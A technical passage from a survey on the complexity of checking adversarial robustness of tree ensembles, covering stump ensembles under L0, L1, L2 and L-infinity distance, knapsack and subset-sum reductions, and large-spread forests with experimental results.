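When an attacker may change at most k of the d features, k is a radius under L0 distance. If all features are 0 or 1, changing a feature means flipping it, so an attack is a set of features. Ordyniak and colleagues give the obvious algorithm, which goes through every set of at most k features, flips those features in x, and runs the model. The answer is "yes" if any run gives a different class, and trying smaller sets first also finds r*. The algorithm uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any model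 that runs in polynomial time.

It has to try whole sets of features because some features change the class only when changed together, like x₃ and x₄ in the earlier three-clause example.

For a fixed k, the number of feature sets is a polynomial of degree k in d, the number of features. There are 4,060 ways to choose three of 30 features, and the smaller sets add 465 more. Choosing three of 784 pixels gives about 80 million sets, which take 80 seconds at a million runs per second. Choosing ten gives about 2 × 10²² sets, which would take about 700 million years. The running time therefore depends much more on the budget k than on the number of features.

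When features are real-valued, the attacker must also choose a new value for each changed feature. Neither Ordyniak and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues treat this case in general, but their two algorithms are easy to combine. For each set of k features the attacker might change, all other features are fixed, so the outcome of every split on them is known. Removing those splits leaves an ensemble over k features, and the combined algorithm can search the cells of its grid. Applying Chen and colleagues' bound to each set gives a total time of order d^k·(2Kn)^k.

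Suppose each of 30 features has 20 thresholds. A changed feature then has 20 other intervals to move to, so changing three features allows 4,060 × 20³ ≈ 32 million attacks instead of 4,060. If each change must stay within ε, only the thresholds within ε of the original value count. Chen and colleagues' experiment, which let a single pixel take any value, is the case k = 1.

### Small trees do not remove the exponent

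Ordyniak and colleagues proved that for 0/1 features the check is W[1]-hard in k, even when every tree has constant size. This follows from the earlier forest of five-node trees that encodes the clique problem, with one feature for each member of a network. The starting input selects no members, so an attacker who can change at most k features succeeds only by selecting exactly k members who form a clique.

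The reduction uses the clique size as the attacker's budget, so the k × k Clique Hypothesis applies here too. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to k, and no algorithm can improve on trying all sets by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

That forest has many trees. If both the number and the size of the trees are bounded, the check is fixed-parameter tractable for any k, as explained earlier. For ensembles of decision stumps, there is no need to try all sets of features, because the effect that changing one feature has on the sum does not depend on the values of the others.

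## Ensembles of decision stumps: the measure of distance decides

A tree of depth two or more can make the effect of one feature depend on another, which is enough to make the robustness check NP-complete. A decision stump tests only one feature, so the output of a stump ensemble is a sum of separate contributions, one per feature. Whether an attacker can quickly find the best combination of changes depends on how distance is measured. The check takes polynomial time under L-infinity and L0 distance but is NP-complete under L1 and L2.

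### One step function per feature

For each feature t, let g_t(x_t) be the sum of the outputs of all the stumps that test it. The ensemble computes

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d).

Each g_t is a step function that changes only at the thresholds of its stumps. Suppose two stumps test x₁. Stump A gives +2 if x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 otherwise, and stump B gives −2 if x₁ ≤ 8 and +1 otherwise.

| Value of x₁ | Stump A | Stump B | g₁ |
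|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 3 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 < x₁ ≤ 8 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| x₁ > 8 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

An algorithm can compute such a table by sorting the thresholds, starting with the sum of all the left leaves, and replacing one left leaf with the corresponding right leaf at each threshold. (The formula in Wang and colleagues swaps the left and right leaves, evidently a misprint.) With T stumps, the step functions together have at most T + d steps.

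The rest of this section uses a simpler ensemble, with three features and one stump on each. The input is (4, 3, 3).

| Feature | Output if the feature is at most 0 | Output otherwise | Cost of reaching 0 | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +3 | −3 | 4 | +6 |
| x₂ | +2 | −2 | 3 | +4 |
| x₃ | +2 | −2 | 3 | +4 |

The sum is −7, so the input has class −1, and the attacker must raise the sum by more than 7. A value equal to the threshold goes left, so lowering a feature to exactly 0 is enough.

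| Features lowered to 0 | Sum | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ or x₃ | −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ and x₃ | +1 | 2 | 6 | 4.24 | 3 |
| x₁ and one other | +3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| all three | +7 | 3 | 10 | 5.83 | 4 |

The minimal perturbation r* is therefore 2 under L0, 6 under L1, about 4.24 under L2 and 3 under L-infinity. A complete list is short for three features, but it would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows for 100 features with one stump each.

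### L-infinity: each feature on its own

Under L-infinity distance, every feature can move by up to ε however far the others move. The largest reachable sum is therefore found by maximizing each feature's step function separately between x_t − ε and x_t + ε and adding the maxima. An evading input exists exactly when this total is positive. In the example at radius 3, x₂ and x₃ can reach 0 but x₁ cannot, so the total is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1 and an evading input exists. At any smaller radius, no feature can reach 0, so no evading input exists.

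Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) gave this algorithm in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. Sorting the thresholds takes O(T log T) time, and a single pass through them with a running sum finds the best value for each feature. To find r*, they run the check at up to T + 1 radii in increasing order, which takes O(T² log T) time. Binary search over the same radii reduces this to O(T log T) if the algorithm sorts the thresholds only once, because each check then takes linear time.

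The algorithm also works for more than two classes. The difference between the scores of two classes is again a sum of stumps, so one check for each rival class is enough.

Grouping the stumps by feature before maximizing is important. In the two-stump example, an attacker who starts at x₁ = 5 can get +2 from stump A by moving left or +1 from stump B by moving right, but not both. Adding the best output of each stump gives +3, whereas g₁ never exceeds 0. Andriushchenko and Hein also tried this cruder bound, which is sound but incomplete. For normally trained stumps on a diabetes dataset, it gave 56.5% as the share of test inputs that were misclassified or open to evasion, while the exact figure was 54.5%. For most of the models they trained for robustness, the two figures were identical.

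### L0: sort the effects

An attacker with an L0 budget of k can change any k features by any amount. The best change to feature t raises the sum by

e_t = (largest value of g_t) − g_t(x_t).

These effects add up, so the best attack changes the k features with the largest effects. In the example, the effects are 6, 4 and 4. Changing one feature adds at most 6, which is too little, but changing two can add 10, so r* is 2.

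The largest value of each step function does not depend on the input, so an algorithm needs to compute it only once per model. For each input, the algorithm evaluates the stumps and sorts d numbers. Wang and colleagues give the time as O(T + d log d).

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) applies the same ranking to generalized additive models, which add up one function per feature and include stump ensembles as a special case. The ranking takes polynomial time to find the fewest features to change if the largest and smallest values of each function are easy to compute. This is true of smooth curves made of cubic polynomials as well as step functions.

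### L1 and L2: a shared budget

Under L1 distance, the changes to all features share one budget, so the attacker has to weigh the effect of each change against the distance it uses. The natural rule of starting with the change that has the largest effect per unit of distance can miss the best combination. In the example, this ratio is 6/4 = 1.5 for x₁ and 4/3 ≈ 1.33 for the others. With a budget of 6, the rule lowers x₁ first. That leaves 2, too little for another feature, and the sum stops at −1. Lowering x₂ and x₃ instead uses exactly 6 and raises the sum to +1.

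The rule fails because lowering a feature part of the way has no effect. If lowering x₂ two thirds of the way had two thirds of the full effect, the rule would be optimal. When each feature has one stump, assuming such proportional effects gives a quick upper bound on what the attacker can achieve. With a budget of 4.5, the bound is 6 + (0.5/3) × 4 ≈ 6.67, which is below 7, so the input is robust at that radius. With a budget of 5, the bound is about 7.33, which is inconclusive, although no evading input exists there either.

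The knapsack problem is to choose indivisible items under a shared budget. For stumps with one threshold per feature, every distance gives a version of this problem in which the effects are the items' values and the distance determines their weights.

| Distance | Weight of a change | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | none, but changes above ε are forbidden | take every permitted item with a positive effect |
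| L0 | 1 | take the k most valuable items |
| L1 | the gap to the threshold | knapsack |
| L2 | the square of the gap | knapsack |

If all the gaps are equal, the L1 and L2 versions are as easy as L0. This happens when every feature is 0 or 1.

### The reduction from knapsack

An instance of the knapsack problem has a capacity C, a target D and n items, each with a weight w_i and a value v_i. All of these are positive whole numbers. The problem is to decide whether some set of items has total weight at most C and total value at least D. It is NP-complete, and Wang and colleagues translated it into a robustness check for stumps. The following version of their proof, for L1 distance, corrects an error in how they treat ties.

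The model has one feature per item, and every feature of the starting input is 0. The stump for item i gives

- v_i if x_i ≤ −w_i
- 0 if x_i > −w_i.

We also add ½ − D to both leaves of one of the stumps. If S is the set of items whose features have reached their thresholds, the ensemble computes

f(x) = (total value of S) − D + ½.

Since the values are whole numbers, this is positive exactly when the total value of S is at least D. The starting input has sum ½ − D and class −1. The check uses radius ε = C.

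Suppose the knapsack problem has a solution S. Lowering each feature i in S by w_i changes the input by at most C in total and makes the sum positive, so an evading input exists.

Conversely, suppose an evading input exists within distance C, and let S be the set of features that have reached their thresholds. Each feature i in S moved by at least w_i, so the total weight of S is at most C. The sum is positive, so the total value of S is at least D. Hence S solves the knapsack problem.

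The check is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. The three-feature example is the knapsack problem with weights 4, 3 and 3, values 6, 4 and 4, capacity 6 and target 8. Dividing all the gaps and the radius by the same positive number does not change the answer, so the hardness holds for every positive radius. It does not depend on thresholds lying close together on the same feature, because no feature has more than one stump. Calzavara and colleagues used a similar reduction, from subset sum, for ensembles whose thresholds are kept apart.

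In the published proof, a feature must move strictly farther than the distance that represents its item's weight, and the total value must be strictly greater than D. Knapsack allows equality in both cases. For example, a single item of weight 1 and value 1 solves the knapsack problem with capacity 1 and target 1, but the stump does not change its output within distance 1. Even if it did, the sum would be 0 and the class would stay the same. The version above avoids both problems by lowering the features, so that reaching the threshold is enough, and by adding ½ to the sum.

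For L2 distance, the square of each gap has to represent the weight, so the natural gap is √w_i, but a model cannot store this number exactly if it has infinitely many digits. We therefore round, choosing each gap a_i so that a_i² is between w_i − 1/(2n) and w_i, and the radius ε so that C ≤ ε² < C + ½. The squared distance for any set is then between its weight minus ½ and its weight. Because the weights are whole numbers, any set heavier than C weighs at least C + 1, so a set fits within the radius exactly when its weight is at most C. The same argument with p-th powers covers every fixed p between 0 and infinity, the range in Wang and colleagues' theorem.

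### Pseudo-polynomial time

Knapsack is NP-complete, but a simple table solves it quickly when the numbers are small. The table has one column for every whole-number budget and one row for every feature added so far. Each entry is the largest increase in the sum that the attacker can get from those features within that budget. For the example:

| Features considered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
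| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Each new entry is the larger of two numbers: the entry above it, which leaves the new feature unchanged, and the effect of changing the feature plus the best result for the remaining budget. The last entry is 8, which comes from using 3 of the budget on x₃ and 3 on x₂, each for an effect of 4. Only this entry exceeds 7, so r* is 6. If a feature has several stumps, the algorithm compares all the steps of its step function instead of two options. This method of building a solution from the solutions to smaller problems is called dynamic programming.

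For T stumps and a budget of C, filling in the table takes about (T + d) × C steps. This is not polynomial in the length of the input, because writing down C takes only about log₁₀ C digits. A budget of 10³⁰, for example, has 31 digits but would need 10³⁰ columns. An algorithm like this, whose time is polynomial in the values of the input numbers but not in their number of digits, runs in pseudo-polynomial time.

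In practice, thresholds are rarely whole numbers. If they have three decimal places, multiplying everything by 1,000 makes them whole but also makes the table 1,000 times as wide. L2 requires adding squared gaps, which have twice as many decimal places. Calzavara and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the precision of the features before training, which practitioners often do anyway.

### Rounding the budget

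A verifier can also leave the model as it is and use a coarser table. Wang and colleagues divide the budget into steps of size ν. Their formula gives the attacker one extra step each time it combines a new feature with the earlier ones, which amounts to rounding every gap down to a multiple of ν. Rounding down can only reduce how much of the budget an attack uses, so the table includes every real attack. If it contains no successful attack, the input is robust. But a successful attack in the table might work only because of the rounding, so the verifier is sound but incomplete.

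At radius 5, the example is robust under L1. With ν = 1, rounding leaves the gaps at 4, 3 and 3, and the table proves robustness. With ν = 2, the gaps become 4, 2 and 2. Lowering both x₂ and x₃ then appears to require a total change of only 4, so the verifier raises a false alarm. At radius 3, the table proves robustness even with ν = 2, because the budget rounds to a single step, which is enough for only one of the two smaller changes.

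Rounding reduces an attack's computed distance by less than ν per feature, so false alarms can occur only if r* lies between ε and ε + dν. Wang and colleagues' formula adds up the per-feature distances, so as written it applies to L1. For other measures of distance, Calzavara and colleagues round the p-th powers of the per-feature distances down and the p-th power of the budget up.

### Why this hardness is milder

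The ensembles built from 3-SAT formulas are hard to check even though their leaf values are small, but stump ensembles are hard only if both the gaps and the effects have many digits. If the gaps are small whole numbers, the table above solves the problem. If the effects are small whole numbers, a table with the roles reversed works. It records the smallest total gap needed for each possible increase in the sum.

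If each of T stumps votes +1 or −1, the sum can rise by at most 2T, so the reversed table has at most 2T + 1 columns, however many digits the thresholds have. An exact check of a majority vote of stumps therefore takes polynomial time under all four distances, whereas checking forests of voting trees is already hard at depth two. The same table works for boosted stumps if every leaf value is a multiple of, say, 0.01, because the number of possible sums is then small.

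Approximating r* is also easier than for ensembles in general, because finer rounding in the table makes the estimate as close as desired. The minimal perturbation under L-infinity, r∞, is easy to compute. The L1 distance of any change is at least its L-infinity distance and at most d times as large, so r* under L1 lies between r∞ and d·r∞. To estimate r* with a relative error of at most α, set ν = α·r∞/d. The rounding error is then less than dν = α·r∞, which is at most α·r*, and the table needs only about d²/α columns. With 20 features and α = 1%, that is 40,000 columns. The smallest successful change in the table gives a proven lower bound on r*, and its L1 distance without rounding gives an upper bound.

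Such an algorithm is called a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, because its running time is polynomial in both the input length and 1/α. The well-studied schemes for knapsack usually approximate the highest value within a given capacity, which here is the largest increase in the sum within a fixed radius. *A Nearly Quadratic-Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (2023) gives a scheme that takes about n + 1/α² steps for n items. *0-1 Knapsack in Nearly Quadratic Time* (Jin, 2023) gives an exact algorithm that takes about n + w² steps, where w is the largest weight.

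Both results seemed close to optimal because of a conjecture about how fast (min,+)-convolution can be computed. This means finding, for every possible budget, the split between two lists of options that gives the smallest total. Merging the tables for two groups of features requires such a convolution. According to *Faster 0-1-Knapsack via Near-Convex Min-Plus-Convolution* (2023), even the classic table was optimal for some ranges of weights and values under this conjecture. By November 2026, a faster algorithm for convolution of whole numbers had refuted the conjecture. In *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) used that algorithm to lower the exponent of 1/α from 2 to 1.981. The practical gain is tiny, and knapsack remains NP-complete.

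### Certified error rates

Andriushchenko and Hein used their exact L-infinity check to train stumps for robustness as well as to test them. At each step, the training algorithm adds the stump that most reduces the loss under the worst permitted change to each training example. The table gives the share of test inputs that the model misclassified or that an attacker could cause it to misclassify, with all features scaled between 0 and 1.

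| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 98.5% | 10.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 54.5% | 31.8% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 42.8% | 22.6% |
| Handwritten digits, 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 85.4% | 3.6% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.9% | 9.2% |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 100 or roadworks | 8/255 | 9.9% | 6.7% |
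| Traffic signs, speed limit 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 53.7% | 27.6% |

These were strong results in 2019, but robust training raised the ordinary error rate on all eight datasets, for example from 4.7% to 11.2% on the RNA data. Robustly trained trees of depth four had lower robust error than the stumps on every dataset except diabetes, but checking them exactly required a solver that can take exponential time.

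In 2020 Wang and colleagues tested their rounded table on five of these datasets, using ensembles of 20 stumps trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method. The L1 error rates the table certified were at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact ones, and it ran 40 to 120 times as fast as an exact solver. The test was fairly easy for the exact solver, since 20 stumps have at most about a million combinations of outputs. Robustness can depend heavily on the distance used. In the exact L0 check, changing a single feature was enough to defeat the model on 95.6% of the breast cancer inputs and on all of the diabetes inputs, counting those it already misclassified.

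Wang and colleagues also trained stumps for L1 robustness. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) later certified much lower error rates at the same radii, but for a different kind of model.

| Dataset | L1 radius | Stumps trained for L-infinity | Stumps trained for L1 | Smoothed stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 99.3% | 35.8% | 16.1% |
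| Diabetes | 0.05 | 35.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.5 | 57.1% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Digits, 1 or 5 | 1.0 | 17.5% | 16.2% | 1.9% |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 1.0 | 44.2% | 33.5% | 5.9% |

A smoothed model adds random noise to the input and predicts the class that the stumps would give most often. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the probability of each class, so if one class has a clear majority, no change within a certain radius can alter the prediction. If the stumps give the predicted class with probability q under noise drawn uniformly from −λ to λ in each feature, the smoothed model is robust up to an L1 distance of 2λ(q − ½). For q = 0.9 and λ = 1, the radius is 0.8. Gaussian noise gives a similar guarantee for L2.

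Horváth and colleagues compute q exactly for stumps, whereas for most models it can only be estimated from many random samples. The noise in each feature is independent, so the step functions contribute independently to the sum, and a table much like the one for knapsack gives the probability of every possible sum. To keep the table small, they round the leaf values to about 100 levels when they build the model. The guarantee is sound, but it applies only to the smoothed model and is a lower bound on its r*. The minimal perturbation of the original stumps remains NP-hard to compute.

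The method also combines two distances, which suits records with both numbers and categories. For the categorical features, Horváth and colleagues add up the largest effects, as in the L0 check, and shift the distribution of sums by that amount. On the Adult income dataset, they certified 73.9% accuracy, averaged over the classes, against numerical changes of L2 size 0.25. Certified accuracy fell to 61.7% if an attacker could also change one categorical feature, and to 46.2% with two.

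## Ensembles whose thresholds are kept apart

Stump ensembles are easy to check under L-infinity distance because each feature contributes separately to the sum. Deeper trees each test several features and share many of them, so changing one feature can affect many trees at once. In 2023 Calzavara and colleagues identified a class of ensembles, called large-spread, that an algorithm can check one tree at a time even when the trees are deep.

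### The large-spread condition

An ensemble is large-spread for an attack budget k if every two thresholds on the same feature in different trees lie more than 2k apart. Thresholds within a single tree can be arbitrarily close, and two trees with no features in common always satisfy the condition.

As a result, changing a feature by at most k can cross thresholds of only one tree. If a feature with value x could cross a threshold v in one tree and v′ in another, both thresholds would lie within k of x and so be at most 2k apart, which the required spacing rules out. This holds for L1, L2 and L-infinity distance, because under each, a perturbation of size at most k changes no single feature by more than k.

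Calzavara and colleagues give an example with a budget of 2 and three trees whose thresholds on x₁ are 10, 12 and 17. Suppose all three trees vote for the correct class and each switches its vote if x₁ crosses its threshold. The table shows which trees' votes an attacker can switch from each of four starting values of x₁.

| x₁ | Values within reach | Tree with threshold 10 | Tree with threshold 12 | Tree with threshold 17 |
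|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 to 13 | yes | yes | no |
| 14 | 12 to 16 | no | yes | no |
| 15 | 13 to 17 | no | no | no |
| 16 | 14 to 18 | no | no | yes |

From 11, lowering x₁ to 10 switches one tree and raising it past 12 switches another, but no value does both. The ensemble is therefore robust at this input even though two of its three trees are not. This conflict cannot arise between the thresholds 12 and 17, because they are 5 apart and no starting value is within 2 of both. The ensemble is not large-spread for a budget of 2, since 10 and 12 are too close, but it is for any budget below 1.

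The hardness proofs for deeper trees depend on thresholds that coincide. In the ensemble built from a 3-SAT formula, any two clauses that share a variable test it at 0.5, so the ensemble is not large-spread for any budget. Spreading these thresholds out between the values for "false" and "true" would not make it large-spread, because an attacker who can change "false" to "true" can cross all of them.

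### How attacks on different trees add up

The smallest attack on a tree is the smallest change to the input that makes the tree predict the wrong class. In a large-spread ensemble, the smallest attacks on two different trees always change different features, as long as each attack is within the budget. This is because such an attack changes a feature only to cross a threshold in the tree it targets, and no other tree has a threshold on that feature within reach. An attacker can therefore make both changes at once, and each tree reaches the same leaf as it would if it were the only tree attacked.

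Conversely, any change within the budget that switches several trees splits into separate attacks on those trees, because each changed feature crosses the thresholds of at most one tree. Each of these attacks is at least as large as the smallest attack on its tree, so the smallest change that switches a given set of trees is the sum of their smallest attacks. Its size is the sum of their sizes under L1 distance, the square root of the sum of their squared sizes under L2, and the largest of their sizes under L-infinity.

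For a majority vote of m trees, with m odd, this gives the following check:

1. Run the single-tree algorithm on every tree to find the size of its cheapest attack. A tree that already votes for the wrong class has size 0. If a tree has no attack within the budget, set its size to infinity.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 of the sizes are finite, the input is robust.
3. Otherwise, sort the sizes and combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest. An evading input exists exactly when the result is at most k.

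Starting with the attacks that need the smallest perturbations is optimal because all votes count equally. If the trees have N nodes in total, the first step takes O(N) time and the sorting takes O(m log m), so the check takes O(N + m log m). Under L-infinity distance, sorting is unnecessary because it is enough to count the trees an attacker can switch.

Suppose that an ensemble has five trees and the attacker's budget is 2. The smallest attacks on four of the trees have sizes 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, and each changes at most one feature. The fifth tree has no attack. The attacker needs three votes, and the three smallest attacks have a combined size of 2.5 under L1, about 1.8 under L2 and 1.5 under L-infinity. The input is therefore robust only under L1.

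A forest of 101 trees of depth six has up to 64¹⁰¹ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸² combinations of leaves. If the forest is large-spread, the check visits at most 12,827 nodes.

### The condition under L0 distance

Under L0 distance, two thresholds on the same feature are at distance 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. Neither distance exceeds 2k when k is at least 1, so the condition requires that no two trees share a feature. An L0 attacker can move a feature to any value and so cross any threshold on it, so one change to a shared feature could affect both trees.

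The requirement is the same for every budget from 1 up, so one model works for all of them. Because no two trees share a feature, changing three features can affect at most three trees. But the requirement soon uses up the available features. With 784 pixels, a forest of 101 trees has fewer than eight pixels per tree on average. A credit model with 20 features can have at most 20 trees that make any split.

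### Training by pruning and shifting

Training algorithms don't normally produce large-spread ensembles. One remedy is to train a large forest and keep only trees that together satisfy the large-spread condition. But Calzavara and colleagues proved, by a reduction from the clique problem, that deciding whether a forest contains s trees that together satisfy the condition is NP-hard.

Given a network, the reduction creates one feature for every pair of members who are not connected. Each member becomes a tree that tests the feature of every pair that includes them, with threshold 1. Two trees share a feature, and so a threshold, exactly when their members are not connected. A set of s trees is therefore large-spread exactly when the s members form a clique. The reduction works for every distance and every budget. Each tree has to be a chain with one split per feature, because a full tree that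 tested one feature per level could be exponentially large.

In the earlier network with members a, b, c and d, the unconnected pairs are a and d, and b and d. The tree for d tests both features, the trees for a and b test one each, and the tree for c is a single leaf. The largest large-spread set consists of the trees for a, b and c.

The practical obstacle is more basic. In the ordinary random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees already violated the condition, apparently because the trees reuse a few important features and often learn the same thresholds for them. Pruning alone would have left a single tree. Their training algorithm therefore also moves thresholds:

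1. Train a random forest with two to six times as many trees as needed, and pick one tree at random.
2. From the remaining trees, add the one with the fewest features that conflict with the trees already chosen.
3. For every two thresholds that are too close, draw a random amount between k/2 and 3k/2. Lower the smaller threshold and raise the larger one by this amount.
4. Repeat step 3 until no conflicts remain, since moving a threshold can create new ones. If some remain after 100 or 500 rounds, discard the new tree.
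5. Return to step 2 until the forest is large enough or no trees are left.

The algorithm shifts thresholds without considering the training data, so it can move a threshold away from the value that best separates the classes. Larger forests and budgets require more shifts. To reduce conflicts, the algorithm can divide the features into groups and train part of the forest on each group. Trees from different groups cannot conflict, but each tree has fewer features to learn from.

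Training up to 75 trees took less than 150 seconds on every dataset. The slowest case, a forest of 101 trees of depth six on the Webspam dataset, took about half an hour at the largest budget.

### Results for majority votes

Calzavara and colleagues tested these forests on four two-class tasks: telling T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST, telling handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, detecting malware in REWEMA, and detecting spam pages in Webspam. The table gives the results for forests of 101 trees of depth six under L-infinity distance. Only correctly classified inputs count as robust. A range means that the verifier for ordinary forests could not decide some inputs within a second.

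| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 96% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST | 0.005 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA | 0.005 | 98% | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
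| Webspam | 0.0002 | 94% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the images, the condition lowered accuracy by at most four points and greatly improved robustness at the larger budget. The results on the two security datasets were worse. On REWEMA, the error rate rose from 2% to 11% even at the smallest budget, which made the large-spread forest about as accurate as an ordinary forest of 25 trees of depth four. On Webspam at the largest budget, 101 large-spread trees were less accurate than 25 (85% against 89%) and less robust (82% against 85%), because the extra trees had too little room for their thresholds.

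The large-spread malware detectors relied less on a few informative numerical features and more on categorical ones. This makes them look robust, because a change of 0.015 cannot turn a categorical feature from 0 to 1. They might be less robust against an attacker who can change categories.

Calzavara and colleagues timed their verifier, CARVE, against SILVA, an existing verifier that works for any tree ensemble and is exact under L-infinity distance. They ran both on the MNIST test set of about 4,200 images, with 101 trees, a budget of 0.015 and limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory per image.

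| Verifier | Forest | Total time | Peak memory | Unsettled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVA | ordinary | 14,448 s | 64 GB | 190 |
| CARVE | large-spread | 129 s | 0.03 GB | 0 |

Even with ten minutes per image, SILVA left 166 images unsettled. The comparison reflects a developer's choice between two kinds of model, but it does not separate the effect of the new algorithm from that of the new model, because Calzavara and colleagues did not run SILVA on the large-spread forest. SILVA might also have checked that forest quickly.

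### Boosted ensembles

In February 2024 Calzavara and colleagues released an extension to boosted ensembles, whose trees output numbers instead of votes. Attacks on individual trees can still be added together, but the smallest ones are no longer always the best, because an attacker may have to choose between a small change with little effect on the sum of the outputs and a large change with a greater effect.

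Their example is a tree that first tests x₁ ≤ 10. If the test holds, the output is 0.2 for x₂ ≤ 5 and 0.8 otherwise. If the first test fails, the output is 0.3 for x₂ ≤ 8 and 0.6 otherwise. The input (9.1, 0.1) has class −1 and reaches the leaf with value 0.2. If features change in steps of 0.1, the attacker has three options.

| New leaf value | Increase in the sum | Change to x₁ | Change to x₂ |
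|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | none | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 8 |

The last option is never worthwhile, since the second has a greater effect and requires a smaller perturbation under L1, L2 and L-infinity distance. Which of the other two is better depends on the rest of the ensemble.

Under L-infinity distance, the choice is easy because the attacks do not share a budget. In time of order N, the check finds the best leaf within distance k in each tree and adds up the increases. An evading input exists exactly when the total is enough to change the class. The large-spread condition makes this total exact. Without it, treating the trees separately guarantees only an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve, like the cruder bound that Andriushchenko and Hein tried for stumps.

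Under L1 and L2 distance, the attacker again faces a knapsack problem. The pseudo-polynomial table for stumps works here too, except that each row represents a tree rather than a feature, and the options in each row are that tree's leaves.

### The reduction from subset sum

No polynomial-time algorithm exists for L1 or L2 distance unless P = NP. Calzavara and colleagues proved this for L1 by a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the positive whole numbers s₁, …, s_m add up to G.

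Each number s_i has its own feature x_i and its own stump, which outputs 0 if x_i ≤ s_i and s_i otherwise. The ensemble predicts class +1 if the sum of the outputs is at least G. Every feature of the starting input has the small value ζ = 1/(m + 1), so the ensemble predicts class −1 for it. The budget is G. No two stumps share a feature, so the ensemble is large-spread for every budget.

To switch stump i, the attacker must raise x_i by slightly more than s_i − ζ. Suppose the attacker switches a set S of stumps and evades the model.

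- The outputs must add up to at least G, so the numbers in S have a total of at least G.
- The changes must fit within the budget, so the total is at most G + mζ, which is less than G + 1.

The total is a whole number, so it must be exactly G. Conversely, if the numbers in S add up to G, switching their stumps uses slightly more than G − |S|ζ, which is within the budget. An evading input therefore exists exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution.

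For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, ζ is ¼. With G = 8, switching the stumps for 3 and 5 succeeds because it requires a total change of just over 2.75 + 4.75 = 7.5 and gives a sum of 8. With G = 7, that change is too large, and switching only the stump for 6 gives a sum that is too small. No other attack works either, which is the correct result because no selection of these numbers adds up to 7.

The published extension to L2 distance, which squares the thresholds, leaf values, budget and cut-off, does not work. For the numbers 3 and 3 with G = 4, the thresholds and leaf values become 9, and the budget and cut-off become 16. Switching both stumps then gives an output of 18 at a distance of less than 12.8, so an evading input exists even though the subset-sum problem has no solution. The proof works if the thresholds are close to √s_i, the leaf values are s_i, the cut-off is G and the budget is about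 √G, with the same kind of rounding as in the L2 proof for stumps.

The check takes polynomial time under L0 distance, although Calzavara and colleagues state that it is NP-hard in this case too. Their table has one column for each possible number of changed features, so it has at most d + 1 columns and takes time of order N·d to fill in. Their proof does not establish NP-hardness because it creates s_i features for every number s_i, so a 30-digit number would need around 10³⁰ features.

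As with stumps, the hardness under L1 and L2 requires leaf values with many digits. If the values have few digits, the reversed table used for stumps, again with one row per tree, solves the problem in polynomial time.

### Results for boosted ensembles

Boosting algorithms add trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, so thresholds can be kept apart during training. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM so that once a tree has a threshold on a feature, later trees cannot use thresholds within 2k of it on the same feature. Later trees can adapt to this restriction, whereas the forest algorithm shifts thresholds after training.

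The table gives the results at the largest budget for each distance. Calzavara and colleagues used SILVA for the ordinary models under L-infinity and an exact integer-programming solver under L0 and L1, with a limit of ten seconds per input. The ranges again arise because some inputs were left unsettled. On Webspam, the solver was too slow to give a useful estimate.

| Dataset | Distance and budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
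|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity, 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0, 3 | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| MNIST | L0, 3 | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
| MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 80–88% | 84% |
| Webspam | L-infinity, 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |
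| Webspam | L0, 3 | 99% | 96% | unknown | 79% |
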